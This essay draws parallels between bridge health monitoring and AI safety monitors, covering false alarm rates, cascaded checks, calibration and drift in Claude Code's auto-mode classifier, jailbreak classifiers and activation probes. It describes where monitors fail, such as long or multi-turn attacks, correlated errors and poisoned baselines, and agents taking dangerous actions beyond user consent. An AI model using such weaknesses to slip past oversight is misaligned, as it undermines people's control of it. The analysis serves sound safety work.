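The same calculation is possible for the AI monitor in Claude Code's auto mode. The agent can read and search files without a check by the monitor's classifier. It can also edit files inside the user's project unchecked, because version control makes those changes easy to review. The classifier checks all other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they might lead it to approve something dangerous. Anthropic also withholds the results of the agent's actions, such as the text of web pages, because they may contain hostile instructions.

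In March 2026 Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. It missed 17 percent of dangerous actions from real sessions, a figure based on only 52 cases. Anthropic did not report how common dangerous actions are, so the base rates below are assumptions. Each row covers one million actions that reach the classifier.

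| Assumed base rate | Dangerous actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

The monitor blocks nearly the same number of harmless actions in every row. If the agent became safer, a larger share of the alarms would therefore be false, and the monitor would look worse even though it had not changed.

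Letting harmless actions skip the classifier raises precision, as the table also shows. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and nine in ten are file reads and similar steps that are never dangerous. If those steps skip the classifier, the base rate among the remaining actions rises to one in 1,000 and precision rises from 2 to 17 percent. The drawback is that the monitor misses any dangerous action in the exempt group. For example, some users had given Claude Code blanket permission to run shell commands. Auto mode suspends such permissions because they would exempt the commands most capable of causing damage.

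Other researchers have found that AI monitors that do well on balanced tests can produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines software for detecting agents under an attacker's control. One detector ranked a random attack above a random harmless case 88 percent of the time. When attacks made up 2 percent of cases and the threshold was set to catch 80 percent of them, it produced about 12 false alerts for every true one. When attacks made up 0.1 percent of cases, an estimated 0.4 percent of its alerts were true.

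The detector's precision also depended on the kind of harmless case. At the 2 percent base rate, it was 11.7 percent when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9 percent when all were hard to tell from attacks. A bridge engineer would have the same problem after testing a detector only in mild weather. A developer therefore needs to know which harmless cases a false alarm rate was measured on before using it to predict the workload in service.

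*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether LLMs can predict unethical actions before they happen, reports precision at an assumed base rate of 8 percent. No model it tested had both a miss rate of 25 percent or less and a precision of 70 percent or more. The base rate may be too high, since it is the share of users' requests that are malicious, used as a stand-in for how often models misbehave. At 8 percent, a monitor that just met both targets would have a false alarm rate of about 2.8 percent. If only one case in 1,000 were a real failure, the same monitor's precision would be below 3 percent.

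### Waiting for repeated readings

Damage to a bridge usually remains until someone repairs it, so engineers can often wait for more readings before they act. In the method of Kamali and colleagues, the first reading above the threshold produces only an alert. The software then counts further exceedances and calculates how likely so many would be on a healthy bridge. If *s* of *w* readings exceed the threshold, counting the first, this probability is

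*F* = *f* × Σ C(*w* − 1, *x*) *f* ˣ (1 − *f*)ʷ⁻¹⁻ˣ

where the sum runs from *x* = *s* − 1 to *w* − 1, and C(*w* − 1, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* readings from *w* − 1. The system raises an alarm when *F* falls below a chosen limit. If each healthy reading has a 5 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, the limit is 1 percent and the system waits for at most nine readings, the formula reduces to a simple rule. The system raises an alarm if two readings exceed the threshold within five, or three within nine, counting from the first alert.

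On simulated readings, this rule cut the false alarm rate from 5 to about 1 percent and left the detection rate almost unchanged at 62 percent. In a separate simulation of a steel truss with ten readings a day, a similar rule reduced 182 exceedances in a year without damage to 19 alarms. Such rules also delay alarms, and the length of the delay depends on how often the system takes readings. Nine readings take less than a day at ten a day, but more than a week at one a day.

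The formula assumes that one healthy exceedance does not make the next more likely. Kamali and colleagues' results from the Z24, a Swiss bridge that researchers deliberately damaged before its demolition, suggest that this assumption can fail. They did not correct for temperature. They set the threshold so that 10 percent of healthy baseline readings would exceed it, but 23 percent did in a later healthy period. The repeated-reading rule reduced the false alarm rate to 11 percent, but it also lowered detection from 67 to 59 percent. If exceedances had been independent and stayed at 10 percent, the very strict limit they used would have kept false alarms below 0.02 percent. The exceedances probably came in runs, since one spell of weather can affect many readings in a row.

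The results from KW51 look better. Kamali and colleagues' rule raised no alarms from 134 alerts on the strengthened bridge, but they had set the threshold using those same healthy readings. Yan found that the average score of a five-minute recording separated the bridge's two conditions completely. The threshold for single windows caught only about a third of the windows from the deficient bridge. But Yan had only 18 test recordings of the strengthened bridge, and would have to choose a new threshold for the averages.

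AI developers use a similar rule within a single answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system is meant to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A probe scores Claude's activations at every token. During training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one unusually high score would not get a harmless answer flagged. In use, the probe keeps a running average of its scores. This smoothing reduced the share of attacks that succeeded in the researchers' tests, and it worked best alongside a training method that gave more weight to the most suspicious tokens.

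Waiting for more readings does little harm here because a harmful set of instructions usually runs to many tokens. Rules that require repeated readings therefore probably carry over to failures that last or recur, such as a long harmful answer or an agent that keeps searching for passwords, but not to single irreversible actions, such as deleting a database.

### Cascades

A cascade can reduce false alarms without waiting for another event. If an alarm requires both checks to agree, the overall rates are

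*f* = *f*₁ × *f*₂ and *d* = *d*₁ × *d*₂

where *f*₂ and *d*₂ are the shares of harmless and dangerous cases that the second check flags among those the first has already flagged. Neither share can exceed 1, so the second check can remove false alarms but can never recover a failure that the first one missed.

In auto mode, the first check gives a one-word answer and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model considers the same information again, this time reasoning before it decides.

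| | False alarm rate, real traffic | Miss rate, real dangerous actions | Miss rate, simulated data theft |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check cleared about 95 percent of the false alarms, but it also let through about 11 percent of the dangerous actions that the first had caught. At an assumed base rate of one in 1,000, precision rose from 1 to 17 percent. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions. Qwen Code, another coding agent, uses the same two-stage arrangement, according to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026).

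In Constitutional Classifiers++, a probe examines all traffic and escalates about 5.5 percent of it to a separate LLM classifier. The final score at this second stage is a weighted average, 55 percent from the probe and 45 percent from the classifier, so neither has a simple veto. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the probe can flag many harmless conversations because the system escalates them instead of refusing them outright. The extra computation is about 1 percent of what it takes to run the larger model Claude Opus 4.

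In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system's refusal rate was 0.05 percent, compared with the 0.38 percent reported for the original version. The two figures are not directly comparable. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their own comparison, its refusal rate was only 0.073 percent.

| System | Computation relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusal rate |
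|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two LLM classifiers | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system refused slightly more requests than the earlier cascade. Its clearest advantage is that it uses less compute. It also resisted attack best, though that result is based on a single serious vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts.

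The refusal rate includes correct refusals, so it is not quite a false alarm rate. But if one exchange in 100,000 were harmful, which is also an assumption, correct refusals could make up at most 2 percent of all refusals.

### Why the second check must fail differently

Suppose one case in 1,000 is a real failure, and a check catches 90 percent of failures but also flags 1 percent of the other cases. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are real failures, is about 8 percent. Requiring an equally good second check to agree raises precision to 89 percent if the two checks' errors are independent, but it also raises the miss rate from 10 to 19 percent. If the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, precision reaches only 14 percent. If it repeats all of the first one's errors, precision stays at 8 percent.

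Engineers on London's Hammersmith Flyover had trouble finding a useful second check on the broken wires that their acoustic system reported. A blind test had confirmed that the system, which had about 300 sensors, could locate a broken wire in a tendon. Webb, Vardanega and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Structural Health Monitoring Data from Hammersmith Flyover*, tried to confirm the reported breaks with strain gauges on the deck. They calculated that two years of reported breaks would have changed the strain by about 0.2 microstrain, but the readings varied by about 40 microstrain for other reasons. Even losing a fifth of the wires would have changed the strain by less than 10 microstrain.

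So the gauges could neither confirm nor refute the acoustic alarms. Normal strain readings would have been about as likely with broken wires as with intact ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1. If the owner had required abnormal strain readings before acting, the system would have missed almost every real break.

Agreement between sensors can also mislead when they share a monitoring system. In April and May 2011, the measured strain in the deck shifted by about 100 microstrain. Several other strain gauges, displacement sensors and tilt sensors shifted at the same time, and Webb and colleagues found no obvious physical cause. A fault in a single sensor seemed unlikely, but all these sensors belonged to the same monitoring system. A separate system run by researchers at the University of Cambridge might have shown whether the shift was real, but it was out of service at the time.

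Only visual inspection could confirm the acoustic alarms. Inspectors used the alarms to decide which parts of the flyover to examine. They found severe corrosion, and the flyover closed for emergency repairs on 23 December 2011. Inspection was a useful second check because it did not depend on acoustic sensors or on how software interprets a sound. It confirmed that the tendons were deteriorating, but not exactly how many wires had broken.

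Auto mode's two checks are much less independent, because they use the same model and the same information and differ only in the final instruction. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history. A third pass by the same model would probably repeat many of these mistakes.

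Cunningham and colleagues found more benefit in mixing different kinds of check. Their probe and an LLM classifier ranked attempted jailbreaks less similarly than two LLM classifiers did. Combining the probe with the LLM classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two LLM classifiers, and used less compute. The researchers chose each pair's weights using the same attacks they tested it on, which may have inflated the results somewhat, although equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair.

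New information can also make a check more useful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted simulated attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2 percent of those the original had caught. Across all attacks, including those Anthropic had used to make the improvements, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* reports that the checker in OpenAI's Codex can also run read-only queries. This is closer to sending an inspector, because the checker can look at the system itself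 instead of relying on the record of what the agent did.

### Calibrating to a chosen false alarm rate

To keep false alarms within a chosen limit, Schirmer and colleagues set their monitor's threshold by a method called conformal risk control. It requires only harmless examples, which are plentiful for both bridges and AI systems. Their monitor flags safety scores below the threshold λ, so a higher λ means more alarms. For a limit ε and *n* harmless examples, they choose the highest λ for which

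(*n* / (*n* + 1)) × *R*(λ) + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε

where *R*(λ) is the share of those examples that the monitor would flag. The extra term, 1/(*n* + 1), allows for the limited size of the sample. Even if the monitor flags none of the examples, the condition requires at least 1/ε − 1 of them. A limit of 0.4 percent therefore needs 249 harmless examples, and a limit of 0.05 percent needs 1,999. The limit of one in 1.6 million for the Chillon detector would need about 1.6 million healthy windows, or 100 days of recording on all 11 sensors.

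This method keeps the false alarm rate within the limit on average over the sets of examples the operator might have drawn, but an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that breaks the limit. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter method that keeps the rate within the limit for all but a chosen small share of possible sets. It sets the threshold to raise fewer alarms and usually needs more examples, and in their experiments it caught fewer failures. Both methods assume that the examples come from the same distribution as the cases the monitor will be used on, and neither guarantees a limit on missed failures.

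The operator must also decide what counts as one false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues count a whole answer as a false alarm if its score falls below the threshold at any step, while auto mode's 0.4 percent applies to single actions. At that rate, if false alarms were independent, a harmless session with 100 checked actions would have a 33 percent chance of at least one wrongful block.

This makes counts of blocked actions hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, a customer, included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. At the March false alarm rate, though, sessions with about 26 checked actions would include a block just as often even if the agent never did anything dangerous. The rate may have changed, but Anthropic did not report a new one in August. The rate matters more now because, according to the *Claude Code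 Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode.

### The cost of a false alarm

No false alarm rate is right for every monitor, because the consequences of an error differ so much. The rule for closing the Streicker Bridge applies more generally: if acting costs *c* and prevents a loss *L* when the failure is real, it pays on average when the probability of failure exceeds *c*/*L*. In terms of the evidence, this means acting when

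likelihood ratio > (*c* / (*L* − *c*)) × ((1 − *b*) / *b*)

The likelihood ratio here is for a particular reading, not for alarms in general. If a failure is 1,000 times as bad as a needless intervention and one case in 1,000 is a failure, any reading with a ratio above 1 justifies acting. If one case in 100,000 is a failure, the ratio must exceed about 100. The required ratio rises as failures become rarer and falls as they become more serious.

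A needless closure of the Streicker Bridge would cost about $140,000, while a false alarm in auto mode usually causes one retry. At a precision of 0.2 percent, blocking is worthwhile on average if a dangerous action does more harm than about 480 needless retries. An action that could delete a company's database easily meets that condition. The same precision would be far too low to justify closing the bridge, which requires 16 percent.

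Retrying does not always get an agent past a false alarm. After three blocks in a row, control returns to the user, or the task ends if no user is present. At the March rate, the chance of three independent false alarms in a row is about one in 16 million. But if a harmless task requires a kind of action that the classifier misjudges, the agent may trigger the same false alarm each time it tries. An average rate can hide errors clustered in one place like this, as at Chillon.

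Bridge owners can lower the cost of a false alarm by ordering an inspection before they consider closing the bridge. They can also change the threshold as conditions change. Li, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk*, treat each decision as a choice between closing the bridge now and waiting for more data. The lower of the two expected costs at time *t* is

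*V*ₜ = min{*C*(close), *C*(stay open) + γ(1 − *q*) E[*V*ₜ₊₁]}

Here *C*(close) and *C*(stay open) are the expected costs of the two actions, and *C*(stay open) includes the risk of failure before the next decision. The probability of such a failure is *q*, γ discounts future costs, and E[*V*ₜ₊₁] is the expected cost from the next decision onwards. The method simulates possible future readings to find the threshold with the lowest expected total cost, and repeats the calculation when new data arrive. Li and colleagues prove that this does no worse than any fixed threshold, and they apply it to the fracture of a steel truss member and the failure of a stay cable. An owner still has to supply credible costs and a credible model of how the bridge deteriorates.

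Waiting is useful in this calculation because more data will arrive before most bridge failures. For an irreversible action by an AI agent, the next reading may come only after the damage, so it makes more sense to vary the threshold with the possible harm than with time. Auto mode does this roughly, by letting the agent read files without a check, weighing most other risky actions against what the user asked for, and being designed never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside party.

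## Separating harmless change from real damage

A threshold calibrated on harmless cases keeps its false alarm rate only as long as the harmless cases stay the same. A healthy bridge's sensor readings change with the weather, often by more than damage would change them. Engineers predict how a healthy bridge should behave under current conditions and look for damage in the difference between the prediction and the readings. Developers of AI monitors need a similar method, because new kinds of users, longer tasks and model updates change harmless traffic.

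### Why a healthy bridge's frequencies move

The simplest model of a vibrating bridge is a mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*. Its natural frequency is

*f* = (1/2π) √(*k*/*m*)

so a 10 percent loss of stiffness lowers the frequency by about 5 percent. Damage reduces *k*, but weather and traffic also alter *k* and *m*.

Warmth softens a bridge's materials, asphalt most of all. *Some remarks on the influence of temperature-variations, non-linearities, repeatability and ageing* (Maas, Schommer and colleagues, 2015) gives the stiffness of asphalt as about 20,000 megapascals at −10 °C and 500 at 40 °C. The effect of temperature on a bridge's first natural frequency varies between bridges. The frequency changed by about 0.7 percent per degree on a small bridge at Useldange in Luxembourg, but by only 0.1 percent per degree on the Z24 in Switzerland, which was still about six times as sensitive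 as the Tsing Ma Bridge.

Traffic adds mass, which lowers the frequency. The shaking from traffic and wind also varies, and tiny cracks in concrete make it less stiff when the shaking is stronger. When Maas and colleagues raised the shaking force at Useldange from 900 to 5,400 newtons, the measured frequency changed by 2.4 percent. Normal ageing changed the bridge's frequencies by up to 2 percent in three years. Even with the force and temperature held as steady as possible, two measurements on real bridges within half an hour could differ by 1 percent.

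Heat can also change how the ends of a bridge are held. On a highway overpass described in *Tracking the normal modes of an overpass highway bridge* (2025), the frequency of the sideways vibration rose from 4 Hz to about 5 Hz in summer, although heat usually lowers frequencies. The expanding deck also made one lengthwise vibration disappear, so a monitor that relied on that vibration would have had nothing to measure for part of the year.

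### A year of weather and a month of damage

The Z24 bridge crossed the A1 motorway between Bern and Zurich. It had no known structural problems, but it had to be replaced because a new railway needed a bridge with a longer side span. Before the demolition, researchers recorded the bridge's vibrations and the weather every hour from November 1997, then damaged the bridge in stages in August and September 1998.

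In *One year monitoring of the Z24 bridge*, Peeters and De Roeck (2000) used the recordings to examine whether engineers could tell the effects of weather from those of damage. The first four natural frequencies had varied by 14 to 18 percent before anyone damaged the bridge. Air temperatures ranged from −9 to 36 °C, which at 0.1 percent per degree would change the frequencies by only about 4.5 percent. Much of the remaining variation probably came from frost, which stiffens the asphalt and the soil around the supports.

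*Modal Identification and Damage Detection on a Concrete Highway Bridge* (Brincker, Andersen and Zhang, 2002) lists the frequencies at each stage of the damage tests. The table gives the first three, in hertz.

| Stage | First | Second | Third |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Undamaged | 3.88 | 5.02 | 9.83 |
| Pier lowered by 20 mm | 3.87 | 5.06 | 9.84 |
| Pier lowered by 40 mm | 3.86 | 4.93 | 9.77 |
| Pier lowered by 80 mm | 3.76 | 5.00 | 9.40 |
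| Pier lowered by 95 mm | 3.69 | 4.92 | 9.25 |
| Foundation tilted | 3.84 | 4.65 | 9.71 |
| Just before tendons were cut | 3.84 | 4.69 | 9.75 |
| After the last tendons were cut | 3.83 | 4.72 | 9.72 |

The largest fall in the table is 7.4 percent, in the second frequency after the foundation tilted. The seasonal variation was about twice that. Gowdridge, Dervilis and Worden (2022), in *On the application of topological data analysis*, report a wider gap, with changes of about 30 percent from temperature and 7 percent from damage. They may have measured the seasonal range differently, but by either figure, an alarm on the raw frequency would respond mainly to the weather.

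Although the tendons keep the concrete in compression, cutting them left all six frequencies that Brincker and colleagues tracked within 0.7 percent of their previous values. The researchers point out that natural frequencies depend on stiffness, not strength. Correcting for temperature can reveal a frequency change that the weather has hidden, but these cuts caused hardly any change.

### Subtracting the weather

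The standard correction starts with a baseline that pairs each frequency with the temperature at the time, ideally for at least a full year. Engineers fit a line to these pairs by regression, choosing *a* and *b* to make the squared errors as small as possible:

predicted frequency = *a* + *bT*

For each new reading, engineers subtract the predicted frequency from the measured one. They plot the difference on a control chart, a running plot with limits that readings from a healthy bridge should rarely cross.

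Suppose the baseline for an imaginary bridge predicts a frequency of 3.94 − 0.004*T* hertz, where *T* is the temperature in degrees Celsius. The slope is roughly the same as the Z24's. The remainders in the baseline have a standard deviation of 0.01 Hz, and the engineers set the limits at three standard deviations, or ±0.03 Hz.

On a 25 °C day, the bridge vibrates at 3.85 Hz. The prediction is 3.84 Hz, so the remainder is +0.01 Hz and the system raises no alarm. On a 5 °C day, the bridge again vibrates at 3.85 Hz. The prediction is now 3.92 Hz, so the remainder is −0.07 Hz and the system raises an alarm, because 3.85 Hz is far too low for a cold day.

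Small, lasting changes need a more sensitive chart. If damage lowers the frequency by 0.02 Hz, a single reading has only about a 16 percent chance of falling below the lower limit. Engineers can instead plot a weighted average of the remainders:

*Z*ₜ = λ*r*ₜ + (1 − λ)*Z*ₜ₋₁

Here *r*ₜ is the latest remainder and λ is the weight it receives. With λ = 0.4, averaging halves the standard deviation if the remainders are independent, so the limits shrink to ±0.015 Hz. The average's expected values over the first three readings after the damage are −0.008, −0.0128 and −0.0157 Hz, so the third is outside the limits.

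This approach can work with very little equipment. In *Minimal Information Data-Modelling (MID) and an Easily Implementable Low-Cost SHM System* (2023), O'Higgins, Hester and colleagues monitored a 36-metre steel bridge with one accelerometer and two temperature sensors that together cost about £370. They concluded that their models could reliably detect a frequency shift of 0.01 Hz. In *Refinement and Validation of the Minimal Information Data-Modelling (MID) Method* (2024), the team applied the method to four more UK bridges, using a system that cost £300. The average detectable shift across 15 models was 0.021 Hz.

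All the bridges were in service, so these figures describe sensitivity to a change in frequency, not damage found. For the first bridge, the team estimated that the method could detect a 23.6 percent loss of stiffness in one place or a 1.7 percent loss across the whole bridge. The Z24 results show how much damage a detectable shift might represent. Lowering the pier by 80 mm changed the first frequency by 0.12 Hz, which a method sensitive to 0.021 Hz would easily detect. Lowering it by 40 mm changed the frequency by 0.02 Hz, and cutting the tendons changed it by 0.01 Hz.

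### When the spread changes too

Such a regression corrects the average reading, but cold weather can also make readings more variable. If the standard deviation in the example doubled to 0.02 Hz during frost, readings from a healthy bridge would cross the ±0.03 Hz limits about 13 percent of the time instead of 0.3 percent. The obvious remedy is to divide each remainder by the spread expected at that temperature.

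Maes, Neumann and Gertheiss (2026) tried to separate harmless change from damage on the KW51 railway bridge in Belgium in *Covariate-Dependent Functional Principal Component Analysis for SHM*. They followed one natural frequency that rises sharply in cold weather, apparently because the ballast under the tracks freezes. Temperature and a small daily pattern explained about 80 percent of its variation. The remaining variation was larger on colder days.

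The researchers ran two control charts, each designed to give one false alarm every 500 days. The first was corrected only for the average, and the second for both the average and the spread. In the baseline period of about 550 days, the first chart raised 17 alarms, 14 of them on days at or below 2 °C, and the second raised one.

Over the next year and a half, workers replaced some of the rails. This was maintenance, not damage, but the new rails lay on the bridge for several days and added about 120 kg per metre. The first chart raised no alarm for this work but raised five at other times. The second raised an alarm on the last day of the work and on each of the next two days. It later raised five more, which the researchers consider probably false.

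The improvement is less clear than the fall from 17 alarms to one suggests. That fall occurred in the data the researchers had used to fit their model. In the later period, both charts raised about five false alarms, when their design implied about one. The second chart also had a higher threshold, calculated by a method that allows for similar readings on consecutive days, and the higher threshold alone may have removed some of the alarms.

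AI developers can put a monitor's scores on a similar chart. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed baseline. If *F*(*x*) is the share of scores at or below *x*, the software looks for the largest gap between the two sets:

*D* = max |*F*recent(*x*) − *F*baseline(*x*)|

The software raises an alarm when *D* exceeds a threshold. In 800 test runs with four safety classifiers, it correctly detected a change in 86.8 percent of runs. With a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 prompts on average. But most of the changes replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones. The test therefore shows that the software can detect a different mix of prompts, but not whether it would detect a classifier that was slowly becoming less accurate.

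As at KW51, more varied conditions caused false alarms. Leong's false alarm rate was 5.4 times as high on mixed traffic like that of a real service, unless the threshold was recalibrated on representative traffic. A developer who calibrates on one customer's prompts and then opens the service to everyone will probably get more false alarms too.

### Conditions missing from the baseline

A regression can be badly wrong outside the conditions it was fitted on. Suppose the baseline in the worked example included no freezing weather, and the bridge's frequency rises by 0.02 Hz for every degree below zero. At −5 °C the healthy bridge would vibrate at 4.04 Hz, but the line predicts 3.96 Hz. The remainder of +0.08 Hz would trigger a false alarm. If damage had also lowered the frequency by 0.08 Hz, the reading would match the prediction and the chart would not reveal the damage.

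The Z24 data from before the damage include a fairly cold winter. Gowdridge and colleagues count 720 of those 3,475 readings as taken in freezing weather. At KW51, monitoring began in October 2018 and strengthening work started the following May, so the record of the bridge in its original state includes no summer. *Higher-Order Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) finds that temperature and humidity also change how the bridge's frequencies vary together. Weather that is both hot and humid is rare in Belgium, so even a baseline of several years may contain few examples of it.

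Very long prompts played a similar role for Google DeepMind's Gemini probes. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on shorter prompts, then tested them on prompts padded with code from software repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and contained coding requests from the same set as the short ones.

| How the probe combines its token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
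|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Sum of 20 separate maximum scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The first two probes missed most long attacks because a short harmful request has little effect on an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The third raised false alarms on long harmless prompts because it used a maximum, which is more likely to be high by accident in a longer text. For example, if each harmless token independently has a one in ten million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.01 percent chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has about a 9 percent chance.

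All five probes look usable on short prompts, so a test without long prompts would not have revealed the problem. LLM monitors can have the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three LLMs tested, missed 11 percent of short attacks but 55 percent of long ones.

The probes made more errors on conversations over several turns, even though the researchers had included such conversations in training. The probe they selected for further work, which uses ten-token averages, missed 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns. It also flagged 11 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, compared with 7 percent of single harmless prompts on the subject. These conversations were synthetic and are only indirect evidence about agents that work for hours. Longer tasks may also lead to different kinds of failure, as OpenAI found with its long-running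 model.

A change of users did less harm in the same study. The probes were trained on ordinary traffic from one Google product and tested on coding prompts from another, where their false alarm rates ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 percent. Kramár and colleagues do not give the rates on the original product, so the size of any increase is unknown, but these rates are far below the 82 percent that one probe reached on long prompts.

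There is less direct evidence on model updates. Retraining a model can change what its activations represent, so a probe trained on the old version may become inaccurate. Leong cites research by Sahoo and colleagues (2026) in which small changes in a model's internal representations sharply reduced the accuracy of safety classifiers that relied on them, while the classifiers' confidence stayed high. A bridge engineer would expect to take a new baseline after resurfacing the deck, and it seems prudent to do the same after a model update.

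Bridge engineers have to wait for a hard winter, but AI developers can create the conditions missing from their data, as Kramár and colleagues did by padding prompts with code. Training on such prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, but testing on them would reveal the monitor's weakness before users encountered it.

### A baseline that already contains the failure

Engineers often install sensors on bridges that have been in use for decades. Zhang and Liang (2025), in *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure*, note that many structures have no measurements from when they were healthy. If engineers record a baseline later, it includes any existing damage as part of the bridge's normal condition. That baseline can still help them detect further deterioration, but steady readings show only that the bridge has not changed much since monitoring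 began.

The first recordings of the KW51 bridge were made while its connections were deficient, and strengthening them changed the bridge's natural frequencies considerably. A monitor with a baseline from those first recordings would treat the deficient bridge as normal and could raise an alarm about the repaired one.

An AI developer who calibrates a monitor on past traffic takes a similar risk, because the supposedly harmless examples may include attacks that nobody noticed. Suppose 1 percent of the examples are attacks, these attacks score highest, and the developer sets the threshold to flag at most 0.5 percent of the sample. The monitor will then miss at least half of them. The developer will see a false alarm rate within the limit and have no reason to suspect a problem.

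The risk is greatest with small or hastily collected samples. Leong's score chart, for instance, takes its baseline from the first 100 or 200 prompts in a stream. In the experiments these prompts came from a known reference set, but that can't be assumed in a live service. Having people review the highest-scoring examples among those presumed harmless before setting the threshold would take little effort, and would be like inspecting an old bridge before recording its baseline.

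### Corrections that remove the damage

Repeatedly updating the baseline to account for changing conditions can hide slow damage. If the frequency of the imaginary bridge falls by 0.0005 Hz a week, it will have fallen by about 0.05 Hz after two years, well outside the limits of ±0.03 Hz. But if engineers refit the baseline every month using only the previous month's readings, each new reading will differ from the prediction by about 0.003 Hz at most, apart from ordinary scatter. The chart will probably never raise an alarm about the decline.

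Engineers can also remove evidence of damage by accident when they have no thermometer and infer the weather from the frequencies themselves. Maas and colleagues suggest principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in which measurements vary together. If several frequencies usually fall together in warm weather, engineers can remove this shared change and examine the rest. At the Z24, though, lowering the pier by 95 mm reduced all six frequencies by between 2 and 6 percent, and this correction might remove part of that drop as if warmth had caused it. The correction would be less likely to hide the effect of the tilted foundation, which lowered the second frequency by 7.4 percent but the first by only 1 percent.

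Measuring temperature helps engineers avoid mistaking damage for the effect of warming. At the Z24's rate of 0.1 percent per degree, it would take almost 50 °C of warming to explain the 4.9 percent fall in the first frequency, and a thermometer could easily rule that out. For an AI monitor, a developer could similarly use prompt length, language, product and model version to check whether a change in scores has a harmless cause, though none of these is tied to the scores as closely as temperature is tied to stiffness by known physics.

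Leong keeps the score baseline fixed so that it cannot slowly adapt to the changes it is supposed to reveal. But a permanent, harmless change, such as a new group of customers, will then keep triggering alarms until someone updates the baseline. Before updating it, the developer needs to know that the change is harmless, and the scores alone cannot establish that.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) uses labelled examples to separate harmless change from real damage. Its software wraps an existing safety classifier and estimates how likely each decision is to be correct. A change in these estimates can signal drift without new labels. The software then tries to repair its estimates, and retrains the classifier only if the repair fails within a fixed budget of labelled examples. In a test, it detected all ten attack campaigns, each involving a type of harm left out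 of the software's training. Most episodes of drift needed no change to the classifier.

A correction can also fail by doing nothing. Leong tested a method that recalibrates a monitor by giving more weight to old examples that resemble current traffic:

*w*(*x*) = *p*new(*x*) / *p*old(*x*)

*p*new(*x*) and *p*old(*x*) describe how common an example like *x* is in the new and old traffic. To estimate the ratio, the software trains another classifier to tell the two apart. For three of the four safety classifiers, that classifier separated old and new traffic perfectly, which pushed every weight down to the minimum allowed. All the old examples then counted equally, as they would with no correction, and the software gave no warning. Compressing the data to 32 dimensions first made the method work better for two of the safety classifiers, at least for changes in traffic over time.

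### Sensitive features

Keith Worden, Charles Farrar and co-authors describe a general principle of structural health monitoring. Unless engineers extract features carefully, the more sensitive a measurement is to damage, the more sensitive it is to changes in the environment and in how people use the structure.

Maas and colleagues consider a bridge's natural frequencies more sensitive to damage than its mode shapes, the patterns in which the bridge bends as it vibrates. But Brincker and colleagues note that mode shapes are less sensitive to temperature. They recommend relying more on frequencies if engineers can correct for temperature, and more on mode shapes otherwise.

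Gowdridge and colleagues looked for a feature that would avoid this compromise. They treated each set of four frequencies from the Z24 as a point in four-dimensional space and compared the shapes formed by groups of points. By their measure, the readings from the damaged bridge differed most from the other groups, with a score of 0.129 compared with 0.095 for freezing weather. The ranking depends on dividing each group's total by its number of points. The damaged group had the fewest points, and before the division the freezing group had the higher total. The adjusted score stayed almost the same when the researchers split the warm-weather readings in half, which supports the adjustment. But they compared complete groups after the event, so an operator could not yet use the method to judge a single new reading.

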